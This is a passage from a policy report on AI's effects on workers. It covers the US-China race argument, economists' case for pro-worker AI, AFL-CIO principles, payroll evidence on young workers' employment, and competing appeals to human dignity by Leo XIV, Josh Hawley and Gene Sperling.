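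Leach thinks the senators took up these ideas after industry witnesses had presented them. But Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth, so he can't have got the idea from their testimony. He could have heard it from lobbyists earlier or reached it on his own.

The evidence that industry dominated the hearings is also weaker than Leach suggests. The paper says industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but its table lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them solely as "tech industry". Three others have two labels, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

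Leach also sees a contradiction in industry testimony, because companies describe AI as unstoppable but warn that regulation would stall it. The race argument can reconcile the two claims. If AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, American rules could still affect which country leads. The argument is especially useful to a company opposing a rule, because the company can agree that AI is dangerous and still say that restraint would achieve nothing.

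### Does it matter that the speakers have something to gain?

Someone who profits from a claim can still believe it and be right. Even Transformer's article accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

It is often impossible to tell belief from self-interest by looking at who made money. Soon after publishing his essays about the race to AGI, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely expected a vast build-out of AI would make those investments, but so would someone who wrote the essays to attract investors.

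People's sincerity about the race argument is easier to judge from what they do when it conflicts with their own interests. Keith Rabois of the investment firm Khosla Ventures told the Hill and Valley Forum that his firm would not consider investing in China because of the race. Amodei has asked for tests that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Neither case is conclusive, since Rabois may see few good investments in China and safety rules may burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more. Nvidia's lobbying to sell chips to China suggests less sincerity, unless the company really sees the race as one for market share.

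Officials also have their own reasons to worry about China. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" found that the idea comes largely from governments and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. Critics in the same literature say it also serves technology firms and defence contractors. Both explanations can be true. Samm Sacks of New America calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. People with many different aims therefore have a reason to use the argument, whether or not they believe it.

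A speaker's stake in the outcome matters most when listeners can't check the facts themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to past groups that had privileged information, stood to gain, and exaggerated foreign threats. One possible example, reported by the New Yorker and cited by Transformer, is from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have believed what he said, but nine years later there is still no good public evidence of such a project.

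The same caution applies to critics of the race. Transformer discloses in its article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That foundation also funded RAND and the Georgetown centre, which helped to shape Biden's chip policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It has therefore funded both a leading critique of the race story and institutions that helped to put that story into practice. Leamer, who questions Anthropic's commercial motives, works for a network that gets most of its disclosed money from the founders of an investment firm and the president of a competing AI company.

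Unions also have a stake, because they lose members and dues when AI replaces the workers they represent. Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) describes two events held in the same week of March. At the first, funded by technology companies including OpenAI and Google, executives and officials praised AI. Two days later, labour leaders and a few members of Congress met to plan a response to the threat to jobs, at an event sponsored by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The unions' stake doesn't make their warnings about jobs false, just as Palantir's contracts don't prove that the Pentagon was spending enough on AI.

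## What would AI built to help workers look like?

The labour leaders who met in Washington in March 2026 worried that AI would take their members' jobs. Whether that happens depends partly on which tasks AI takes over, how much money this saves, and whether AI also creates new work for people.

Economists study how technology affects workers with a model that divides production into tasks and assigns each one to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used the model to separate three effects of technology. Automation displaces people from tasks they used to do. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the work that people still do. Finally, technology can create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings back work for people.

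### How pay can fall while output rises

A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and ten tasks. Buyers spend the same amount on each task, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. At first, people do eight tasks and machines do two. Output is worth $10 million, of which workers get 80 percent, or $80,000 each.

Machines then take over two more tasks, and the workers who did them move to the six that remain. Output rises 20 percent to $12 million, but labour's share falls to 60 percent, so average pay falls 10 percent to $72,000.

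Pay would have risen if the machines had saved more. With six tasks left, workers earn more than before only if output grows by more than a third. If it grew by half, to $15 million, each worker would earn $90,000, even though the workers' share would still be 60 percent.

If the example with the smaller saving also includes two new tasks that only people can do, people do eight of twelve tasks and their share recovers to two-thirds. If the new tasks also lift output to $13.2 million, average pay is $88,000.

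| Situation | Tasks people do | Output | Labour's share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 8 of 10 | $10 million | 80% | $80,000 |
| Automation, small saving | 6 of 10 | $12 million | 60% | $72,000 |
| Automation, large saving | 6 of 10 | $15 million | 60% | $90,000 |
| Small saving plus two new tasks | 8 of 12 | $13.2 million | 67% | $88,000 |

The output figures are invented, but the shares follow from the number of tasks. New tasks matter because they raise labour's share, which cheaper production alone doesn't do.

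Displaced workers often can't do the work that is left, though the example assumes they can. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, where automation was also removing jobs. After 1980, automation kept removing factory and clerical jobs, but much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education. Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 percent.

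### Which tools make workers more valuable?

Acemoglu and his co-authors, all economists at MIT, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if someone needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while air traffic controllers need years of training.

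Many useful inventions fail this test. A robot that installs electrical cable makes an electrician's knowledge of cabling worthless. A better cable stripper makes the electrician faster, but pay can still fall if the price of the work drops by more than output rises. A pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, lets a medical technician take a measurement that used to require a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. That is good for the technician but may be bad for the others. The economists call technology unambiguously pro-worker only when it creates new tasks, as computer networks and fibre optics did for electricians.

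They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One would guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so airlines would stop paying for trained mechanics. Another would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it would also help novices compete with veterans. The third would teach mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

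Some real tools resemble the second one. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has built an assistant that compares a worker's photographs and notes with a large database of past faults and suggests repairs. Engineers can correct its advice, and it has reportedly halved the time they need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for electricians and engineers but have no wage data. An employer could also respond to faster reports by hiring fewer engineers.

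A common objection rests on that uncertainty. The economist Joshua Gans wrote that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and, having read the paper, was not sure anyone did. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the free-market think tank AEI, builds on his criticism, arguing that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs that no planner in Washington can foresee.

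Acemoglu and colleagues' examples partly support the critics. A social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities helped develop Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that talks cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists count only Empowerment Companion as potentially pro-worker, but they guess that the two use much the same technology. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

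A government that tried to pick pro-worker inventions in advance would often pick badly. But it can regulate how employers use a tool without predicting what inventors will create, and it can stop favouring automation in the tax code without knowing which machines companies would otherwise buy. The difficulty of prediction is therefore a much stronger objection to subsidies for particular products than to either of these policies.

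### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues think that companies buy too few pro-worker tools, but they concede that nobody has authoritative figures and that their evidence is anecdotal. The tools may simply be less profitable or harder to build, since profit should be reason enough for companies to buy tools that make them more productive. But the economists give reasons why companies might choose automation even when it is less productive.

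One reason is bargaining power. Suppose a company produces $100 million worth of goods with skilled workers who are hard to replace. The workers earn $60 million and the owners get $40 million. A machine that made these workers replaceable might lower output to $95 million but cut their pay to $45 million. The owners would then get $50 million, so they would want the machine if it cost less than $10 million, despite the lower output. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

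AI developers have their own incentives to automate work rather than build tools for workers. The leading companies know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or be bought by them tend to follow. Many people in the field also see AGI as its highest goal, and a company that expects to replace workers within a few years has little reason to build tools for them.

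The economists suggest nine ways for government to change this. The first is to use its buying power. Public insurance programmes paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. Governments could therefore ask for tools that support nurses and teachers, and Medicare and Medicaid could pay for AI-assisted care by nurse practitioners. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. This precedent shows that government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can choose one that makes staff more valuable.

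Three more proposals concern how government works: hiring AI experts, funding research on how people and AI can work well together, and running prize competitions instead of awarding ordinary contracts. Two would change companies' incentives by taxing labour and software more equally and by enforcing antitrust law against dominant technology companies. Another would give people legal rights over their expertise, so that an employer could not freely train an AI system on the work of the employees the system will replace.

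The last two are a stronger voice for workers and looser licensing rules. With better tools, a nurse practitioner could take on some of a doctor's tasks, and a paralegal some of a lawyer's, if the law allowed it. Looser licensing is an awkward fit for a pro-worker programme, because it helps one group of workers by exposing another to competition. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades.

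### What unions want in the workplace

The economists mostly want companies to build different tools, while unions put more weight on who decides how employers use them. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025) sets out eight principles on behalf of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers. In the launch statement, the federation's president, Liz Shuler, rejected the "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights and dignity.

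The first principle is bargaining. Employers should negotiate with unions before they introduce AI, give notice if it will eliminate jobs, and help displaced workers with income and retraining. Hollywood screenwriters show what workers might bargain over. They welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to craft a story, and AI threatened to make that knowledge cheap.

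Bargaining has limits, though. The AFL-CIO's unions represent fewer than one in ten of the roughly 170 million US workers. Bargaining only over wages can also backfire, because higher pay gives owners a stronger reason to replace workers with machines, as in the $100 million company example. A union that can also negotiate over the machines is better placed to prevent this.

The federation also wants limits on surveillance and automated decisions. It says employers should tell workers what data they collect, and collect it only if workers opt in. A person should review automated decisions about hiring, pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal, and workers should be able to appeal without retaliation. Amazon's use of its Flex app to "deactivate", or dismiss, drivers is an obvious case for this rule.

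Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, has monitored employees in their homes in Colombia, using software that analyses live video and sound from their workspaces. The software logs people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers a screenshot if it detects them eating or looking at a phone. Requiring consent might not help these workers much, because someone who needs the job may feel unable to refuse. A ban on the most intrusive monitoring, or an agreement negotiated by a union, would protect them better.

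The AFL-CIO wants to make worker and union involvement in research and design a condition of public funding. It argues that the people who do a job know its needs better than a distant engineer does. A Chinese delivery platform shows how attention to the details of a job can help workers. Its couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tend to work longer hours and stay longer on the platform, began to outperform the others. The developers noticed the problem themselves, so the case is better evidence for designing tools around the details of a job than for giving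 unions a formal role.

The principles on transparency would require employers to explain in plain language how an AI system reaches decisions about workers. Staff could overrule the system when their professional judgement differed, especially on safety. Companies whose systems harmed people would face large financial penalties. Public agencies would have to negotiate with their workforce before adopting AI tools.

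The AFL-CIO dismisses many short retraining courses as "band-aid" programmes and prefers apprenticeships and training centres that unions run jointly with employers. It says these have a proven record of leading to good jobs but gives no figures. Its remaining principles cover discrimination, election misinformation and copyright, which matters most to performers and writers.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

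The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

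They found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

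The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young people in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. But much of the AFL-CIO's programme protects people who already have jobs. Notice of layoffs and the right to appeal a dismissal don't help graduates who can't get hired. Apprenticeships could help, if employers offered them in the occupations where hiring has fallen.

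The study also shows that researchers can partly distinguish AI that complements workers from AI that replaces them once people are using it. That is more than critics of pro-worker AI allow, though it is not the same as predicting the effects of a new invention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models, which separates uses that replace a person's work from uses that support it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks. Where people mainly used it for support, there was no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. In later data, the pattern held for automation but was mixed for supportive use.

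One possible explanation is that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. If so, companies may later run short of experienced staff because they trained too few beginners.

However, the study does not establish that AI caused the decline. When the researchers compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. It is equally possible that AI replaces what colleges teach, in which case this comparison hides part of its effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which is too small to rule out chance.

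Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Iscenko and Millet, cited in a Brookings review, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and as interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the damage to office work. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is harder to explain by interest rates.

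*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found an effect on pay instead. It used data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 between occupations where people used Claude heavily and other occupations. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the heavily exposed occupations relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no significant change. The total loss was $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

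Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a gap in employment with little difference in base pay. The two results conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a fall in their employment could easily be too small to see in figures for a whole occupation. Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime and tips, which might have fallen. But Edlich and Slok present their result as causal, which assumes that pay in the two sets of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. That is a demanding assumption, because the pandemic affected office work and service work very differently.

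Other evidence from 2026 also shows small effects overall. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which draws on the same payroll company's data, shows that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1 percent higher in July than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. The payroll figures stop just as, by Amodei's account, AI progress was speeding up, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the most recent models.

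### What if AI could do nearly everything?

Pro-worker AI is possible only if people still have something to contribute. If machines took over nine of the tasks in the ten-task economy, labour's share would fall to 10 percent, and output would have to reach eight times its original level just to keep average pay at $80,000. New tasks would not help if machines could do them as soon as they appeared.

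In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that AGI is distant and that AI works better as a partner than as a replacement. A system that works alone has to be right almost every time, they say, but a tool that is far from perfect can still help a skilled worker, as a stethoscope helps a doctor. The speed-up in AI progress later that year weakens their argument, because employers can leave AI systems to work alone on more tasks as the systems become more reliable.

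Their other answer is stronger. They say that because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, it would be foolish to stop investing in human skills on the assumption that it is near. A tool that makes nurses more valuable for ten years is worth building even if something replaces it in the eleventh. The case is weaker for an investment that takes a decade to produce benefits, such as long professional training, because AGI could arrive first, and a young person choosing a career bears much of that risk alone.

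The law could also reserve some tasks for people. The AFL-CIO demands that a person review every automated dismissal, which would create work for people however capable the software became. But such work would pay well only if it required scarce expertise, and merely approving the system's recommendations would require little. If AI did nearly all the rest, most people's living standards would depend less on how workplace tools were designed than on who owned the machines and how governments shared out the income from them.

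## What does an appeal to human dignity add?

Suppose a company automates a job that paid $50,000 a year, and the government then pays the former worker $50,000 a year for life. Another worker keeps their job and gets a 5 percent raise, but new software now times every trip to the toilet. If only income counts, the first worker has lost nothing and the second is better off. People who appeal to human dignity think both may have been harmed.

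Dignity doesn't depend on economic output, so people don't lose it when they lose a job. But employers and governments can fail to respect it. Immanuel Kant's test, which all sides of this debate could accept, is whether they treat a person as an end, and not purely as a means to someone else's ends. An employer that uses the toilet-timing software fails that test. But the test doesn't settle whether a society owes people work as well as money. A pope, a Republican senator and a Democratic economic adviser have each tried to answer that question.

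### Leo XIV on work and on the race

On 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter setting out Catholic teaching. It builds on *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial economy and began the Church's modern teaching on labour.

Leo XIV sees work as one of the main ways people grow. Through it, they use their abilities, support their families and learn to build together what nobody could build alone. A rich society that employed only a few people would therefore harm the rest, even if it fed them, because it would leave them in "forced inactivity" and without responsibilities.

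He welcomes machines that take over arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks. But he wants protecting jobs to remain the general rule, and says that higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing them. Companies that introduce AI should also take verifiable steps to protect employment, retrain staff and involve them in the change.

His standard also covers people an American jobs policy would overlook. He writes about the poorly paid workers who label data and screen disturbing material for AI companies, and about children who crush ore for the minerals in electronic devices. Dignity in this sense doesn't depend on nationality, so a policy that protected American workers by shifting harm to foreign workers would not meet his standard.

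Leo XIV also wants to "disarm" AI, that is, to free it from a mentality of armed competition that is now economic as well as military. He describes a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, driven by the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. He criticises both the powers that want to keep their supremacy and those that want to seize it, though he doesn't name the United States or China. Disarming AI would mean ending monopolies' control over it, opening it to public debate and sometimes adopting it more slowly, but not rejecting it. In war, it would mean never leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

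These passages don't explain what a government should do if its rival keeps racing. Leo XIV calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race, and he thinks it is irresponsible to treat conflict as inevitable. That is a serious moral objection to the race, but it won't reassure an official who thinks China would exploit American restraint. Most of his workplace proposals don't depend on settling that disagreement, because a company can retrain its staff without an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

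### Hawley on vocation and self-government

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave his version in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He wanted to guarantee every American the right to a vocation, or meaningful work that pays enough to support a family. He had a political reason as well as a religious one. He told Compact magazine in February 2026 that a republic needs independent citizens, and that people cannot be independent without access to productive work.

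Hawley (2026) was also worried about who makes decisions about AI. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he described a meeting in Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents questioned a planned $6 billion data centre. The city council approved it anyway, and a few weeks later voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. On this view, a decision about AI can be wrong because the people it affects had no say, even if it makes them richer.

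Hawley spent much of the 2025 speech attacking transhumanism, the aim of using technology to surpass human limits such as ageing and death. He quoted the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took this to show contempt for ordinary people, especially those who live by physical labour, and argued that transhumanism also drives the race to AGI and superintelligence.

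He offered little evidence about what today's AI developers believe, and a haulage company that buys self-driving lorries probably just wants to save on wages. He partly anticipated this objection by arguing that AI serves transhumanist goals whatever its supporters think. If so, his case depends on what AI does to jobs and power, and would be just as strong if nobody in Silicon Valley were a transhumanist. His 2026 op-ed doesn't mention transhumanism and calls AI a tool that people can use for good or ill.

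### Sperling's three conditions

Gene Sperling directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama. Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, an essay in the journal Democracy, proposes three conditions for economic dignity:

1. People can provide for their families and also be there for the most important moments of family life.
2. Neither the accident of birth nor later misfortune stops anyone from pursuing their potential.
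3. People work with respect, and without domination or humiliation.

These conditions are easier to check than a general appeal to dignity. One in four employed American mothers goes back to work within three weeks of giving birth, which matters under the first condition. Some meat-processing workers have had to wear nappies because the production line left no time for toilet breaks, which matters under the third. Figures on average pay would not show either fact.

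If AI reduces the need for labour, Sperling wants to use part of the wealth it creates to pay for "double dignity" jobs, which give dignity to both the worker and the person they help. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, but there are about 1.5 million skilled workers to support them. About 40 percent of these workers leave within a year. Eight million pupils attend schools without a counsellor. Sperling expects these jobs to survive because many people will still want help from another person, even if a machine could provide it. That is plausible for hugs and encouragement, but less so for advice on college applications.

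### How the three versions differ

| | Leo XIV | Hawley | Sperling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Aid is sometimes necessary but cannot be the only response, because the goal is a life of dignity through work | Opposes it, because work gives people a role that money cannot | Opposes it, and would spend the money on jobs and targeted support |
| Automation | Accepts it if companies protect and retrain workers | Would reserve many jobs for humans | Would use taxes and grants to favour AI that supports workers |
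| Company power | Ends monopoly control and manages data as a shared good | Gives people property rights in their data and has government inspect frontier AI | Strengthens antitrust law and unions, and taxes companies that profit from AI or use it to cut jobs |

These positions differ widely on self-driving trucks. In 2025 Hawley said only humans should drive cars and trucks, and pointed to the 3.5 million Americans who drive trucks for a living. Leo XIV would presumably ask whether the machines relieved people of dangerous work and what the company was doing for its drivers. Sperling admires Singapore's plan for driverless buses, under which existing drivers would help older passengers or retrain for jobs such as managing the fleet. His first condition might even support automating long-haul trucking, which keeps parents away from home for days, provided the drivers could find other good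 work.

Hawley's position may have softened. In the op-ed, he accepted that automation in some fields could create opportunities in others, and he asked the government to help people adapt. He didn't repeat his call to keep machines from driving.

### The dispute over basic income

A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work or need the money. Some technology executives see it as the natural answer to mass automation. Hawley replies that work is about "dignity, not just dollars", and that paying people to do nothing makes their problem worse.

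Sperling also objects to the cost. Andrew Yang's proposal to give every adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, and a plan from OpenAI's Sam Altman would cost about $3.6 trillion. Sperling calculates that for roughly $1 trillion less, the government could pay for 20 million jobs serving others at $75,000 each ($1.5 trillion in total), as well as payments to working families with young children, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for millions of people.

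This comparison makes basic income look more expensive than it has to be. If a well-paid person receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax, the payment counts as $12,000 of spending in the budget, although nobody is richer or poorer. The better measure is how much money moves from some people to others, which depends on the taxes. Sperling's argument that people's needs differ is stronger. A family with a severely disabled child would get no more per adult than any other family, and $1,000 a month would not pay for a full-time carer.

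Sperling cites research that long-term unemployment does more emotional and physical harm than almost any event other than the death of a child or spouse. This supports the view that jobs give people something besides money. But the people in such studies usually lost income too, and lived among neighbours who still had jobs. Their experience doesn't show how people would feel if most of their neighbours had also stopped working and everyone had enough to live on.

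A basic income could also advance dignity in ways that Hawley's argument leaves out. Sperling explains that parents put up with degrading conditions at work because they are desperate to feed their families. A guaranteed income would help with his third condition by making it possible for them to leave those jobs. Because it doesn't depend on having a job, it would also reach people who care for relatives without pay.

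Sperling recognises that someone who looks after a neighbour's disabled child is counted as having a job, but someone who does the same for their own child is not. He would extend tax relief, and in some cases pay, to serious unpaid care and community service. Officials would then have to decide whose care was serious enough and check for fraud, which could be intrusive. Basic income avoids that but requires nothing in return, which many Americans dislike. In a poll he cites, respondents preferred aid tied to some effort or contribution by two to one, even if machines could do almost all paid work. The poll is useful for judging what might be popular, but it doesn't show that unconditional aid violates anyone's dignity.

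A government could pay a modest basic income and also create care jobs, although spending on one would leave less money for the other.

### Is dignity a usable standard?

The principle of human dignity settles some cases. It counts against dismissing someone through an app with no explanation or appeal, however much money that saves. It also helps policymakers decide which facts to collect, such as whether workers can refuse surveillance or go to a parent's funeral. But it can support both banning driverless lorries and welcoming them, so a critic could fairly say that it decides very little. It can't replace evidence about what drivers would do next or how many lives safer lorries would save. "Winning the race" is no more precise, since American officials use the phrase for at least four different contests.

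A more troubling objection is that praising work can demean people who don't have any. Hawley said that a man who cannot work "is not free". Taken literally, that means many disabled and elderly people are not free. In the Compact interview he said that society must care for those who cannot work, and that people get their dignity from needing the love of others and giving it back. That is a better basis for dignity, because it applies equally to someone who will never hold a job. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a free person must be independent through labour.

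Leo XIV handles this better. He bases equal dignity on the belief that God created every person in his image, and he warns against judging people mainly by what they produce. Where technology greatly reduces the amount of work, he wants societies to rethink the link between work and citizenship so that the unemployed can still take part. A non-believer could accept his practical conclusion that everyone should have a real chance to contribute, and that those who can't or don't are worth no less.

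This also means that progress in AI doesn't diminish human dignity. If human worth depended on doing things that machines can't, each new model would reduce it. Dean Ball, who organised the drafting of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, thinks the pope does make human worth depend on such things. According to Letters from Leo's *The Grand Humbling*, he complained that Leo XIV avoids the "grand humbling" of being surpassed by machines by insisting that AI cannot "really" do various things. Leo XIV does write that AI systems feel no joy or pain and do not understand what they produce. Those claims might turn out to be wrong, but his case for equal dignity doesn't depend on them, because people already have equal worth despite enormous differences in ability.

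Technology can also serve dignity by curing diseases and ending drudgery. The newsletter Faster, Please! called Hawley's speech "thoroughly Down Wing", its term for pessimism about progress. Hawley and Leo XIV both welcome medical advances and object only to the ambition to escape every human limit. That leaves many cases undecided. Most people would want a treatment that added five healthy years, and it isn't obvious why one that added fifty would threaten their humanity.

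If slower AI development postponed a cancer treatment by a year, some patients would die so that other people could keep their jobs or have more say. Limits on driverless lorries wouldn't have this effect, because they needn't slow medical research. A general slowdown of frontier AI might, so anyone who defends it on grounds of dignity has to take those patients into account too.

### How Washington and Silicon Valley answered the pope

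Trump administration officials responded differently to the Pope's warnings about AI. On 26 May Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope". Catholic World Report's *Pope's AI warnings come as Americans grapple with data center expansions* reports that he also blamed protests against data centres on propaganda directed by America's foreign competitors. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic and former venture capitalist, told NBC the same day that what he had read sounded "very profound", though he had not read all of it, according to National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026).

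David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, praised the encyclical's focus on dignity but asked how citizens could stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to censor and control them. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group that supports his position, quoted him as calling this "the real alignment problem". His worry is also about dignity, and China's use of AI in Xinjiang shows that it is realistic. The worry is a good reason to limit what governments may do with AI and to keep oversight independent of them, as Leo XIV also wants. But it is a weak objection to a rule that lets workers appeal automated dismissals, because such a rule gives officials no means of surveillance.

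The race with China had already shaped White House policy that month. On 21 May, four days before the encyclical came out, Trump postponed an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to a Politico report quoted by DHInsights, Sacks had told him that federal review of models before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in the race. Within days of the encyclical's release, Trump signed an AI order he had shelved. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* presents this as a sign of the pope's influence. The newsletter openly supports the pope, and the timing alone doesn't show that he changed Trump's mind.

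At the Vatican launch, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah said that every frontier lab, including his own, faces commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, so the labs need critics who don't share those pressures (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). He also warned that if AI displaces workers on a very large scale, nobody has a mechanism for sharing its gains with poor countries. The admission is notable because it runs against his company's interests, although Anthropic also gained prestige from sharing a stage with the pope.

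Letters from Leo reported that most other technology leaders said nothing in the first week. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, shared the text and answered one excerpt with "yes". On the day of the encyclical's release, Altman described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity, though he was not responding to the pope. Bill Gates had endorsed the encyclical by September, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026).

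Some Catholics thought the pope had not gone far enough. Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, argued in The New York Times that AI is "unambiguously evil" and that the Church should resist it outright instead of trying to manage it.

In June, Catholic policy experts told the National Catholic Register that the encyclical was influencing discussions in Congress and could help bring about rules on children's safety and worker protection (Flores, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). That influence is hard to separate from views that legislators already held. Two weeks after the encyclical came out, Hawley asked Americans to judge AI by the dignity of the individual, the sanctity of labour and the priority of the poor. He had named the same three principles in February, three months before the encyclical was published.

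## Would protecting workers cost the United States its lead?

Opponents of many worker protections argue that the United States can't risk them while China is close behind. At a House hearing in April 2026, Republicans warned that overregulation could harm American competitiveness, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026). A particular rule would end the US lead only if it held back American AI capability or adoption by more than the margin over China.

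The US lead in the contest to build AGI is probably between several months and nine months. If it is nine months, a rule that delayed every American developer once, by three months, would leave a lead of six. A rule that permanently slowed American progress by 5 percent would shrink the lead by about 0.6 months a year and use it up in 15 years. A 25 percent slowdown would use it up in three years. These figures assume that China's pace stays the same, but Chinese labs that learn from American models would slow down too.

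A rule that shrinks America's lead without ending it can still do harm, because a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work. But most worker protections apply to companies that use AI rather than those that train it. Requiring a hospital to consult its nurses before buying a scheduling tool doesn't delay any training run. The hospital may buy the tool later, which would slow adoption and leave AI developers with slightly less revenue to spend on their next model.

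### Atkinson's objection and Shuler's reply

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology industry group, opposes limits on automation on economic grounds. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (August 2025), he argued that society often progresses through technologies that replace workers, such as elevator operators and gas station attendants. He said unions' efforts to limit AI would "only lead to slower wage and economic growth", and he wanted unions to press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers instead.

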